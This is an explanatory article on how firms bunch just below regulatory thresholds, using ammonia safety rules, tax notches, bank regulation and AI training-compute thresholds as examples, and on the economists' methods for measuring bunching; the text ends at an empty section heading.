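# Bunching below regulatory thresholds by industrial operators and AI developers

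## Legal thresholds and the firms that stop just below them

Many laws apply only above a threshold, such as a weight of chemicals, a number of employees or an amount of revenue, and some firms near the threshold take care to stay below it. In the United States, federal accident-prevention rules cover plants that hold at least 10,000 pounds of anhydrous (water-free) ammonia, which cools many large cold stores. West Liberty Foods, a meat processor, held 80,000 pounds at one of its Illinois plants. When the company opened a cold store near Chicago in 2015, it chose a refrigeration system that needed only 7,500 pounds. "Being under the 10,000 pound mark was important to us," the store's vice president told the trade journalist Garry (2018).

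A *threshold*, or line, is the number above which a law's duties begin. The *measured quantity* is what that number counts, such as pounds, tons, employees or revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group advising the state, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. Nearly every field of policy has such rules. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from the record-keeping duties of the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on wages. Banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision from the Federal Reserve, and online platforms in the European Union take on extra duties at 45 million monthly users.

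### Why laws use thresholds

Thresholds are usually meant to spare small firms. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. A safety plan for a plant with one compressor takes almost as long to write as one for a plant with five, and the small plant has less income to pay for it. The agency also has a fixed cost for each firm it must register and inspect. *Tax Policy Missing Middle*, a theoretical paper on which firms a government should tax when there is an administrative cost for each one, finds that a cutoff can be the best policy even though some firms shrink to fit under it, leaving the industry with small and large firms but no medium-sized ones. On this reasoning, a cluster of firms just below a threshold does not by itself show that the legislature set it badly.

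*Optimal regulation with exemptions*, by the legal economist Kaplow (2019), makes the opposing point that exempt firms may cause more than their share of harm, partly because they are exempt and partly because the exemption draws harmful business toward them. The second effect does not require any firm to shrink to get under the threshold, since work can move to firms with lower costs. Both papers are theoretical, and only measurement can show which consideration matters more in a given industry, since that depends on how many firms change their behaviour and how much damage they do once exempt.

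Thresholds are also easy to check. An inspector can work out how much ammonia a system holds or count the names on a payroll, but judging how likely a plant is to have an accident takes an engineering study. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that thresholds based on computing power, revenue and spending are popular, despite being imperfect measures, because they are easier to administer and communicate and companies can better predict whether a rule will cover them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also considers how early a quantity becomes known and whether an outsider can verify it. A rule may have little effect if each firm decides alone whether it is covered, and the report cites New York's experience with an earlier AI policy as a warning.

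### Measured quantities and hazards

Legislators care about the hazard of an activity, meaning how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is. Hazard is hard to measure, so the law uses a *proxy*, a more easily measured quantity that roughly rises and falls with the hazard. The amount of ammonia a plant holds, in pounds, is a fairly good proxy because a leak cannot release more than that, but it doesn't reflect the condition of the pipes or how many people live downwind.

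Even when a threshold is a good proxy for hazard, it gives nearby firms a reason to get or stay below it that has little to do with safety, because the legal duties all begin at the threshold while the hazard rises gradually. *IST Ammonia Systems and Regulatory Triggers* (2018), written by a chemical-industry practitioner for Chemical Facility Security News, notes that a plant with 9,999 pounds of ammonia is no safer in practice than one with 10,000, yet the extra pound brings "a host of complicated and expensive regulatory requirements" (IST stands for inherently safer technology). By this account, regulators set a measurable standard for each class of chemical, rounded the results to a reasonable figure, and did not assess the risk at individual sites.

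### Training compute

Some laws on artificial intelligence apply only when training a model takes more than a set number of calculations. Such a model is a very large collection of numerical values, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. In a *training run*, the developer's computers feed the model data and adjust the parameters a little at a time so that its outputs improve. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions. One such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and *training compute* is the total number of FLOPs in the whole run.

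It is a total and should not be confused with speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip working for a week performs

312 × 10¹² × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. At their rated speed, about 53,000 A100 chips would reach that figure in a week, or about 1,000 in a year. In practice it would take more, because chips seldom run at that speed. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold ten times higher. Other laws also consider revenue. California's SB 53, for example, places its heaviest duties on developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold,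 with affiliates' revenue included.

Compute is attractive as a threshold measure largely because a developer can estimate it before training begins and the company that owns the data centre can check it from outside. Heim and Koessler also note that models trained with more compute have consistently made smaller prediction errors and tend to be more capable. However, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. The amount of ammonia at a facility is a much closer proxy for the risk to people.

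*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute regimes and found that none attaches a duty to inference, the running of a model after its training, although extra computation at that stage can improve what the model does. There is also no standard method of counting compute. Heim and Koessler would include only pre-training, the main large run. A recital in the AI Act adds fine-tuning, which is shorter training that adapts an existing model, and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that a computer produces. The same model can therefore have different totals under the two methods.

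### Bunching

*Bunching* is an excess of firms just below a threshold, with a shortage just above it, compared with the pattern that would exist without the threshold. Most firms below a threshold are not avoiding it. A family bakery with six employees, for example, would have six under almost any labour law. France is a well-known example of bunching. Firms there face substantially more regulation once they have 50 employees, and *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (2012) reports that many have exactly 49. There is no obvious commercial reason to prefer 49 employees so strongly to 48 or 51. Economists first studied bunching in relation to taxes, and *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) describes how this research spread to many other fields.

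With a single firm the question is harder, because nobody can observe what it would have done without the line. The vice president of the Illinois cold store, for example, said that the 10,000-pound mark mattered, but Garry also reports several other reasons for the design. The contractor had put the same kind of system into a warehouse in Joliet and calculated a saving of $100,000, or 2.4%, against a conventional one. The new store used 18% less power for its size than a conventional plant in the area. It still runs a safety programme of the kind the federal rules require, so it has not saved as much as it could from being outside them. Its 7,500 pounds is also a quarter below the line, which is a wide margin for a firm whose only aim was to get under it. The company might have built much the same store without the threshold.

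The motive is clearer in a story from Chemical Facility Security News, whose author worked at a plant developing a process that used a 20% solution of ammonia in water, the industry's standard concentration. A federal chemical-security programme used the same concentration to decide which sites to cover. The plant's distributor suggested a new 19% solution to avoid coverage, and the plant changed its formulas.

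Equipment suppliers have noticed the same demand. Evapco, which makes refrigeration systems that need little ammonia, says staying below the threshold is a key objective for many owners and operators of new warehouses and food plants. Evapco has an interest in saying so because it sells such systems, but it presumably would not build its marketing on a concern its customers did not have. Anecdotes like this show that some firms plan around the threshold, but establishing bunching requires evidence of how many do.

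### Three ways to get under a line

A firm makes a *real response* when it reduces the measured quantity, and a *reporting response* when it changes only what it counts or declares. *Splitting* divides one activity among several plants, companies or models so that each falls below the threshold. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Response | Industrial example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
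| Real response | A cold store installs equipment that runs on 7,500 pounds of ammonia instead of 80,000. | A developer shortens a planned training run so that it ends below 10²⁵ FLOP. |
| Reporting response | An operator declares 8,000 pounds for a system that holds 16,500. | A developer leaves fine-tuning and synthetic data out of its declared total. |
| Splitting | An operator builds two separate systems of 7,500 pounds each to do the work of one with 15,000. | A developer trains two specialised models, each below the line, and sells them as one service. |

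A real response can be lawful even when its only purpose is to avoid a rule. The head of a safety firm asked OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, about a tank that could store 20,000 pounds of ammonia but in which the owner kept only 5,000. OSHA (1994) replied that its rule depends on the amount in the process at any particular time, not on the equipment's capacity. An employer who limits the amount to stay outside the rule must have effective controls and be ready to demonstrate that the process is below the threshold at all times.

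Reporting responses are harder to recognise because an honest mistake looks the same. One possible case appears in SAFTENG's *EPA RMP Citations @ fruit processing plant and controlled temperature storage warehouse*, which reproduces the text of a federal settlement. The fruit plant reported 18,088 pounds of ammonia in 1999. In 2006 it told the Environmental Protection Agency in writing that the true figure was less than 8,000 pounds, which put it below the threshold. According to the settlement, the system had contained up to 16,500 pounds before an expansion in 2016. The settlement gives no motive, and the operator may have miscalculated.

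An operator's choice of response matters a great deal to the people who live or work near the plant. A real response may well make them safer, because less ammonia in the pipes means less to leak. But the gain can be trivial. A plant that goes from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 has removed only 2% of its ammonia, yet it is no longer subject to the accident-prevention rules, and if its owner then neglects maintenance, it could become more dangerous than before. A reporting response removes no ammonia. Splitting doesn't reduce the total either, although two unconnected systems limit how much a single leak can release.

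With AI models, even a real response gives less assurance that risk has fallen. Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds relatively hard to circumvent because, for a given model architecture and training algorithm, using less compute will generally produce a less capable and so less risky model. But developers can change the method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Distillation can give a developer comparable capabilities for substantially less compute, and might keep the new model below a threshold entirely. The developer could correctly declare all the compute used to train the new model, and the total would truly be lower, but most of the hazard would remain, much as it did at the chemical plant that went from 20% to 19% ammonia.

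## How the incentive to stay below works and how bunching is measured

Crossing a regulatory threshold usually costs a firm a lump sum, because so much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Economists call such a threshold a *notch*, because the total cost of regulation jumps there. At a *kink*, only the rate changes, as when a higher tax rate applies only to income above a certain figure. Going slightly over a kink therefore adds little to a firm's costs, but going slightly over a notch adds the whole lump sum, so a notch gives the firm a much stronger incentive to stay below.

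### The firm's decision

Suppose a firm would hold z pounds if no threshold existed. Let T be the threshold and F the total cost of complying once the firm crosses it. If z is below T, the firm can ignore the law. If z is above T, the firm's best choice is either to hold z pounds and pay F, or to stay just below T and earn less because its system is smaller than it would like. It has no reason to choose a size between T and z, since it would pay F and still have too small a system.

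The loss from being too small starts slowly and then speeds up. At the firm's preferred size, profit is at its peak and the curve is nearly flat, so giving up the last few pounds costs almost nothing. Deeper cuts reach capacity that the firm really needs. A simple formula with this shape is

loss from stopping at the threshold = k(z − T)²,

where k measures how fast profit falls as the system shrinks. The firm stops at the threshold if this loss is smaller than F, which is the same as

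z < T + √(F/k).

Every firm whose preferred size lies between T and T + √(F/k) therefore stops just under the threshold. Economists call the firm at the top of that range the *marginal buncher*. It loses exactly F by stopping there, so it would be equally well off growing to its preferred size and paying the cost of the rule. The width of the range grows with the square root of F, so a rule that costs four times as much draws firms from a range only twice as wide.

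The following numbers are illustrative. Let T be 10,000 pounds, F $30,000 and k $0.02 per squared pound. A plant that would have held 10,500 pounds loses 0.02 × 500² = $5,000 by stopping at the line, so it stops. At 11,000 pounds the loss is $20,000 and the plant still stops. At 12,000 it is $80,000, and the owner does better to cross and pay. The break-even point is

10,000 + √(30,000/0.02) ≈ 11,225 pounds.

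Suppose that without the law there would be 40 plants in every 500-pound bin, or 0.08 per pound. The range from 10,000 to 11,225 pounds would then have 1,225 × 0.08 ≈ 98 plants. With the law, all of them move down into the bin just below the line, which then has 40 + 98 = 138 plants. The last column of the table shows a variant in which half of those 98 plants do not respond.

| Pounds of ammonia | Plants without the threshold | Plants with it | Plants with it, if half do not respond |
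|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000–9,500 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 9,500–10,000 | 40 | 138 | 89 |
| 10,000–10,500 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| 10,500–11,000 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| 11,000–11,500 | 40 | 22 | 31 |
| 11,500–12,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

### Is $30,000 a realistic cost?

A dispute between OSHA and American farm suppliers produced several public estimates of F. In July 2015 the agency withdrew an exemption that had kept most sellers of ammonia fertiliser outside its process-safety standard, and the industry sued. Asmark's *Process Safety Management (PSM) for Ag Retailers* (2015), a guide for these businesses, reports consultants' quotes of $18,000 to $30,000 for setting up a programme, plus 30 to 40 hours of the owner's time. Falls Radio (2016) gives the trade associations' estimate as $25,000 per site and OSHA's as $2,500. According to the law firm Arent Fox's *OSHA Warning*, the change would have brought about 4,800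 sites under the standard at a cost of more than $100 million, or roughly $21,000 each. A farm leader quoted in the National Law Review put the industry's figure at about $100,000.

So $30,000 is within the range, at the top of the consultants' quotes. It may be low for a plant with no accident plan, because most of the farm suppliers already had a simpler one under the Environmental Protection Agency's rules and only needed to upgrade it. Asmark also expects the programme to take two to four hours a week for as long as it runs. At an assumed $50 an hour, three hours a week would cost $7,800 a year, or $78,000 over ten years, far more than the consultant. F and k have to cover the same period to be comparable, so an owner choosing equipment for ten years should compare ten years of paperwork with ten years of lost profit.

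The two sides' estimates differ by a factor of 40, but the predicted bunching varies much less. With the same k, OSHA's estimate of $2,500 would lead 28 plants to move down from a range of 354 pounds, and the $100,000 estimate would lead 179 to move down from a range of 2,236 pounds. Both sides also had an incentive to skew their estimates, which is one reason to measure what firms do.

### Estimating how many firms are missing

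Real data do not include the second column of the table, the *counterfactual distribution*. The method estimates it from the parts of the data that the threshold does not affect.

*Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) used American tax returns to look for bunching at kinks in the income tax. *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2011) did the same with Danish records and found that larger kinks, and kinks that applied to more workers, produced larger responses. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) then studied notches using tax records from Pakistan, where moving into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's entire income. Kleven links the later surge in such studies to the growing supply of administrative data. Economists have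 since applied the method to labour law, fuel-economy rules, Clean Air Act permits and marathon finishing times.

The Pakistani study also appears as a chapter of Waseem's thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, which sets out the estimator in full. It works as follows:

1. Sort the firms or people into narrow bins by size and count them.
2. Mark off an *excluded range* around the threshold, where the law may have changed the counts.
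3. Fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the bins outside that range.
4. Read off the curve's values inside the range. They are the counterfactual counts.
5. Add up the surplus of actual over predicted counts below the line (the *excess mass*) and the shortfall above it (the *missing mass*).

In symbols, if cⱼ is the actual count in bin j and ĉⱼ the predicted one,

excess mass B = sum of (cⱼ − ĉⱼ) over the excluded bins below T,

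missing mass M = sum of (ĉⱼ − cⱼ) over the excluded bins above T.

For the illustrative plants, B is 138 − 40 = 98 and M is 40 + 40 + 18 = 98. The two should match, since every extra plant below the threshold has come from above it. Waseem uses this to set the upper limit of the excluded range. The pile-up below a notch is usually sharp, so an analyst can choose the lower limit by eye, but the shortage above fades out gradually. Waseem therefore starts with an upper limit close to the threshold and moves it outward in small steps, refitting the curve each time, until M equals B. The margin of error comes from reshuffling the curve's residuals many times and re-estimating everything each time.

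Dividing the excess mass by the counterfactual density gives the width of the range from which firms moved, here 98 ÷ 0.08 = 1,225 pounds. An analyst who knows k can then calculate the cost of the rule, F = 0.02 × 1,225² ≈ $30,000. Without k, the analyst can calculate only the ratio F/k, so a large pile-up may mean either that the rule is expensive or that firms can shrink cheaply.

In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) used bunching to estimate the cost of regulation for American banks. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 put stricter duties on banks at $10 billion of assets and again at $50 billion, and banks bunched below both thresholds. Using a model of how a bank's profit depends on its size, the study estimated that the $10 billion rules cost the equivalent of a 0.41% tax on annual profit, and the $50 billion rules another 0.11%. For a bank with $50 billion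 of assets, the two together come to $4.16 million a year, roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers. Surveys of banks usually produced much larger estimates. The study didn't rely on survey answers, but its results depend on its model of bank profit.

### Why real pile-ups are blurred

Few real data sets have the clean spike and empty bins shown in the table's third column. Equipment comes in fixed sizes, so a plant may have to choose between a system of 9,300 pounds and one of 10,400. Employers can only hire whole workers. The amount of ammonia in a system also varies a little as staff top it up, and careful operators leave a margin below the threshold. Some records are wrong. All of this spreads the pile-up over several bins, so the analyst has to exclude a wider range and rely more on the fitted curve.

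Other firms stay above the threshold even though dropping below it seems more profitable. For a plant that already runs on 10,600 pounds, redesigning the system could cost more than the safety programme. Its manager may also not know about the rule, or may expect to expand next year. The simple model leaves out these *frictions*.

Waseem could measure frictions directly because some incomes in Pakistan made no sense for anyone. For a self-employed person at 500,000 rupees, one more rupee of income brought 12,500 rupees of extra tax. Somebody who earned 505,000 could therefore have worked less and kept more money. In a world without frictions nobody would report such an income, yet about 90% of wage earners and 50 to 80% of the self-employed in these ranges stayed where they were. The correction is to divide the observed excess mass by the share that did respond:

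bunching without frictions = B / (1 − a),

where a is the number of people who remain in the senseless range as a fraction of the number that the curve predicts there. In the last column of the table a is 20/40, or one half, and B is 49, so the formula returns the original 98. For Pakistan it implies that bunching without frictions would be ten times larger among wage earners and two to five times larger among the self-employed.

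This correction is less reliable for regulatory thresholds. No rational taxpayer should earn 505,000 rupees under that schedule, but a plant may have good reason to be at 10,800 pounds. If its k is $0.10 instead of $0.02, stopping at the line would cost it $64,000, so paying $30,000 to cross is the better choice. An analyst would mistake such plants for ones that failed to adjust because of inertia, divide by too small a number, and overestimate the response. The safest place to measure frictions is the first few pounds above the line, because hardly any plant has a business reason to be there.

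Frictions also vary over time and between groups. The share of Pakistani taxpayers at incomes where earning less would have left them with more after tax fell slowly over the four years of data. Mavrokonstantis and Seibold (2022) found that moving to a kink is harder than moving away from one, and that the self-employed adjust much more easily than wage earners. Banks seem to adjust quickly, since Alvero and colleagues' estimates barely changed when they dropped the first several years after Dodd–Frank. In general, though, a small pile-up soon after a law takes effect is weak evidence that firms do not mind the law.

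### Round numbers and overlapping rules

Legislators often set thresholds at round numbers, and people also tend to report round numbers, so a cluster of firms at exactly 10,000 may have nothing to do with the law. In the Pakistani returns, self-employed people tended to report incomes in multiples of 1,000 rupees, with larger clusters at multiples of 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000. Some rounded their monthly income before multiplying by twelve. Waseem corrected for this by estimating the usual cluster at round numbers where no tax bracket begins and subtracting a similar amount at round numbers where one does begin.

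A better way to rule out rounding as the cause of bunching is to check whether the bunching moves when the threshold does. Pakistani companies owed 35% of their profit or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was more, which put a kink at a profit of 1.43% of turnover. *Production vs Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2013), which Waseem also includes as a chapter, found an excess of companies there equal to 4.44 times the height of an average bin. When the government suspended the turnover tax in 2008, the excess fell to 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In 2010 the government doubled the turnover tax rate, which moved the kink to 2.86%, and an excess appeared there.

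Alvero and colleagues ran similar checks in their bank study. They found no excess of banks just below $20 billion or $40 billion, which are equally round numbers, and none just below the Dodd–Frank thresholds before the Act. The bunching at those thresholds shrank when Congress relaxed the rules in 2018.

These tests do not help when several rules begin at the same number. The excess mass then reflects the rules' combined effect, which cannot be separated using the counts alone. For instance, Pakistani wage earners above 500,000 rupees paid a higher tax rate and also had to file a return. An earlier version of the study used a 2008 reform of their tax schedule to isolate the effect of the filing duty, which was small and statistically insignificant. Ammonia presents the same difficulty, because a plant that comes under OSHA's standard must also prepare a more demanding accident plan for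 the EPA. A pile-up under 10,000 pounds could not by itself show which agency's rules the owners wanted to avoid.

### How much can the size of a pile-up prove?

The deepest criticism concerns the fitted curve. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that the amount of bunching depends on two unknowns: how strongly people respond, and how many of them would have been in the affected range anyway. The data supply only one equation, which isn't enough to determine both.

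The $30,000 estimate in the ammonia example depends on the assumption that, without the rule, 40 plants per bin would have held a little over 10,000 pounds. Suppose the true figure was 80 because a popular refrigeration unit needs about 10,300 pounds. The 98 extra plants would then have come from a range only 612 pounds wide, and the implied cost of the rule would be about $7,500. With 20 plants per bin, the range would be 2,450 pounds and the cost about $120,000. A smooth curve fitted to the other bins cannot distinguish these cases, because the bump or dip would lie entirely within the range where the rule changed how much ammonia plants hold.

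Blomquist and colleagues dispute defenders' claim that the method is safe for small kinks because any smooth distribution is close to a straight line over a short enough range. They call this argument circular, since the length of the range depends on how strongly people respond, which is what the method is used to estimate. They object to the polynomial for much the same reason, viewing it as one guess among many that the data allow.

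To show the practical effect, they used tax data like Saez's on American married couples in the 1960s, at the income where the tax rate rose from zero to about 16%. They estimated the *elasticity*, the percentage by which taxable income rises when the share that people keep after tax rises by 1%, in two standard ways, using a straight line inside the affected range and then a polynomial. They then calculated the highest and lowest possible values, assuming only that the hidden distribution stayed between its heights at the two edges of the range.

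| Excluded range around the kink | Straight line | Polynomial | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ± $1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036 | 0.144 |
| ± $2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0 | 0.385 |
| ± $3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0 | 0.908 |
| ± $4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0 | 1.516 |

The analyst chooses the excluded range largely by looking at a graph, and this choice alone more than quadruples the straight-line estimate and widens the bounds even more.

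Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, reach a similar conclusion about kinks. In their re-analysis of self-employed married recipients of an American tax credit, the straight-line method gives an elasticity of 0.77. A weaker assumption, which only limits how steep the hidden distribution can be, gives a lower bound of 0.48, and a model that uses information about each household gives 0.55. The gap is large enough to affect policy, since under a formula of Saez's the best top tax rate would be 37% with an elasticity of 0.77 and 48% with one of 0.48. For unmarried self-employed people, however, the results held up well under different assumptions. The researchers recommend always reporting results from several methods side by side.

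The two critiques differ on notches, which matters because most regulatory thresholds are notches. Bertanha and colleagues prove that an analyst can determine the response from a notch, because it leaves a gap above the line whose width does not depend on how many firms there were. In the ammonia example, the gap would end at 10,612, 11,225 or 12,450 pounds in the three cases, so an analyst could tell them apart. Blomquist and colleagues accept the mathematics but object that it relies on a specific model of preferences and that real data generally have no such gap. The table of illustrative plants supports both positions. The edge of the gap is obvious in the third column, but in the last it is only a drop from 40 plants to 31, which ordinary variation could easily hide.

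Several replies draw on outside information about the missing part of the curve. Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, reports a range of answers under stated limits on the curve's shape, and proposes testing those limits where the threshold has moved or a comparison group is available. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) uses the distribution of a comparison group to fill in the disturbed range. For plants, the comparison could come from a state or a chemical to which the threshold does not apply. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) studied self-employed Norwegians at a tax kink and found that the range of answers was often narrow even under weak assumptions, so the wide ranges in the American data are not inevitable.

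More data would help only up to a point. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, derives how the smallest achievable error at a kink varies with the size of the incentive, d, and the number of observations, n. Up to constant factors, and with a cap at 1, it is

√((γ + d)/(nd²)) + dˢ,

where γ is the share of people who would be at the threshold for unrelated reasons and s, between 0 and 1, describes how smooth the hidden distribution is. The first term is sampling error, and a hundred times more observations cut it to a tenth. The second term is the ambiguity that Blomquist and colleagues identified, and n does not appear in it. A smaller incentive reduces this ambiguity but leaves fewer bunchers to count. If the sample happens to contain none, the conventional confidence interval shrinks to a single point at zero, giving an impression of certainty just when the data are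 weakest. Small samples are an obvious concern with AI, where only a small number of models lie near any compute threshold.

The simpler finding that a threshold changes behaviour still holds. Blomquist and colleagues note that, if preferences vary smoothly, a real pile-up at a kink proves that people respond to the incentive. They object to using the pile-up to calculate how strongly people respond. When the pile-up also disappears when the rule does, as it did in Pakistan, it is hard to think of another explanation. A dollar cost estimated from a single fitted curve deserves much less confidence.

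### Real or reported, and at what cost

Bunching in a measured quantity does not show how firms got below the threshold. Among recipients of the American tax credit, Saez found bunching only among the self-employed, who report their own income, and a simple model of tax evasion could account for it. But the self-employed may also have been the most free to choose their hours, and bunching from adjusted hours would look the same.

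Interpreting bunching can depend heavily on outside knowledge, as it does with the Pakistani company data. If the whole pile-up of 4.44 came from real changes in production, the elasticity of output would be 133, meaning that a 1% increase in what a firm keeps from each sale would more than double its output. If firms could also overstate their costs, the same pile-up would imply that the turnover tax, which firms cannot reduce by reporting false costs, cut evasion by an amount equal to about two-thirds of taxable profit. Both explanations fit the counts equally well, and Best and colleagues favour evasion because an elasticity of 133 is not believable. For ammonia, an inspector could check whether a reported reduction was real by measuring how much is in the pipes.

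The method may miss splitting. If the owner of a plant with 10,600 pounds divides it into two systems of 5,300, there is one fewer plant above the threshold but no additional plant just below it. Since the standard procedure forces the excess below the threshold to equal the shortage above it, it would place the end of the affected range too low and understate the avoidance. The method also misses firms that leave the business or switch to a different refrigerant. Waseem shows that this should be rare just above the threshold, where getting below it costs almost nothing, but it could be common further up.

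It is even harder to tell whether society loses from bunching. In the illustrative case, the 98 plants that stop at the line each give up about $10,000 of profit on average and avoid the $30,000 compliance cost, F, for a combined net gain of about $1.96 million. If their response is real, they also hold about 60,000 pounds less ammonia in total than they otherwise would, a reduction of roughly 6%, but they have no safety programme. If expected damage is proportional to the ammonia held, the neighbours would have been better off with the programme whenever it cuts that damage by more than 6%. Even then, its benefit might be worth less than the money the firms saved. We can't tell which is true from a count of plants by size, because it contains no information on accidents.

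Estimating the effects on other firms also requires a model. Alvero and colleagues simulated the whole banking market and found that the largest banks, which faced the strictest rules, would gain market share because medium-sized banks held back their growth and fewer small banks opened. They estimated that the harm to businesses that depend on bank loans was equivalent to a 0.02% tax on output.

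## Chemical inventories kept under accident-prevention thresholds

The distribution of plants in the worked example is invented, but the 10,000-pound threshold for ammonia is real, and two American agencies use it. OSHA's process-safety standard protects a plant's workers. The EPA's Risk Management Program mainly protects the neighbours, and Congress ordered it after a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Each agency lists dangerous chemicals and sets a threshold for how much of each a single process can contain before its rules apply. The European Union's Seveso rules on industrial accidents also begin to apply at listed quantities.

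### What counts as one process

The threshold applies to each process, not to the whole site, so whether a site exceeds it can depend on where one process ends and the next begins. *Accidental Release Prevention Provisions*, a guide for US military installations on the EPA's rule, defines a process as any use, storage, manufacture, handling or on-site movement of a listed chemical. Vessels joined by pipes count as a single process, and so do unconnected vessels close enough together for one release to involve both.

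The guide gives the example of chlorine, which has a threshold of 2,500 pounds. An installation might keep 1,000 pounds at its sewage works, 1,000 at its drinking-water plant and 700 at various swimming pools. The federal rule does not apply to this total of 2,700 pounds because the stores are separate. If the installation instead kept two one-ton cylinders at the sewage works, they would count as one process above the threshold, and the duties would apply there but not at the swimming pools. States can be stricter, and California's threshold for chlorine is 100 pounds.

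The definition sets no minimum distance, so whether two tanks count as one depends on an engineering judgement about how far a leak or fire would spread. Needing that judgement removes some of the simplicity that makes thresholds attractive.

An operator can also ignore a listed chemical that makes up less than 1% of a mixture. Above 1%, a toxic chemical generally counts by its own weight, unless the operator can show that the solution gives off very little vapour. For a flammable chemical above 1%, the entire weight of the mixture counts if the mixture ignites or boils at a low enough temperature. A 12,000-pound tank of such a mixture counts as 12,000 pounds if the listed chemical makes up 1.1% of it, but as zero at 0.9%. This creates a second notch at 1% concentration, so an operator can get under the weight threshold by diluting the mixture slightly.

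### The duties above the line

An operator must have a safety programme and a written plan ready on the day a process first exceeds the EPA's threshold. The operator submits the plan to the agency, and most of the information in it is public. Every operator above the threshold must also analyse the worst possible release and list serious accidents from the previous five years. The other requirements depend on which of three levels the process falls into.

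| Level | Processes it applies to | Further duties |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | The worst release would not reach the public, and no accident has caused harm off site in five years | Coordinate with local emergency services and certify that no further measures are necessary |
| Program 2 | All processes that fit neither of the other levels | A management system, an accident-prevention programme and an emergency-response programme |
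| Program 3 | Processes under OSHA's standard, or in certain industries such as oil refining, that do not qualify for Program 1 | The same, with a more detailed prevention programme |

Ammonia refrigeration normally falls into Program 3 once the amount of ammonia exceeds EPA's threshold, because OSHA's threshold is the same. EPA's *In the Matter of Tanimura and Antle Fresh Foods, Inc*, a 2026 settlement with a company that cools produce with ammonia in Arizona, lists the detailed prevention and emergency-response requirements for Program 3.

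The EPA's rule takes account of a plant's neighbours only above the threshold. A plant with 50,000 pounds of ammonia in open desert could qualify for the lightest set of EPA duties, while a plant with 9,900 pounds beside a school does not have to file a plan.

Operators can also leave the programme by reducing the quantity below the threshold. According to the military guide, their duties then stop, unlike under some air-pollution rules that were "once in, always in", meaning that a plant once subject to the duties stayed subject to them. The operator of an existing plant therefore has much the same choice as the operator of a planned one, although rebuilding a system costs more than designing it differently from the start.

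### Ways to get under it

The simplest method is to install smaller equipment, as the Illinois cold store did. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication for safety managers, suggests reducing a tank's size before the rule applies. It also suggests redesigning a process to use less of the chemical or none, or moving a tank far enough away that a release from another process would not affect it, which is splitting in the legal sense.

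Capping the fill level is usually cheaper because the operator keeps the same equipment. It is also the easiest method to undo, since one large delivery can put the process back over the threshold. OSHA's 1994 letter about the 20,000-pound tank that held only 5,000 pounds deals with this arrangement. OSHA expects the employer to have documents on both current and past operations showing that the process never exceeds the threshold, but it leaves their form to the employer. A low annual average would not be enough. Putting the burden of proof on the employer is sensible, because an inspector who visits on one day cannot know what the tank held the month before.

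EHS Daily Advisor describes a more formal version, in which the operator asks the state to write an enforceable limit into the plant's permit, though some states may refuse. To be enforceable in practice, the permit needs to set a maximum and require records, such as a log of the tank's level, receipts for every addition, or daily or weekly records of use.

### What practitioners report

Desrosiers (2018), in *Managing Risks Under Legal Thresholds*, a poster abstract for a meeting of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports often seeing companies "stretching the limits of the threshold quantities by fractions of a percent." For ammonia, a fraction of a percent of the threshold is less than 100 pounds, a very thin margin for a system whose contents change whenever staff top it up. Desrosiers adds that some companies rely on OSHA's exemption for flammable liquids in unpressurised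 storage tanks.

*Accidental Release Prevention Provisions* says that many facilities changed their processes to get below the thresholds, and that the rule has probably reduced accident risk more by encouraging this avoidance than by regulating facilities.

Both accounts come from people close to the industry and agree with what the cold store's vice president and the equipment makers said, but neither gives a count. Desrosiers was presenting advice for plants just below the threshold and may have seen an unusual number of them. The guide gives no data to support its judgement about risk. Together, the accounts make it likely that the practice extends well beyond a few companies, but they do not show what share of plants do it or how many would have held less than 10,000 pounds anyway.

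The EPA's register of risk management plans covers only plants above the threshold, so it might reveal a shortage there but not a pile-up below. A separate emergency-planning law requires annual inventory reports, including from plants with less than 10,000 pounds of ammonia, so an analyst could use them to plot both sides of the threshold. The results would need careful interpretation because the reports give totals for a whole site, while the threshold applies to one process, and some operators may round to 10,000.

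### Inspections near the line

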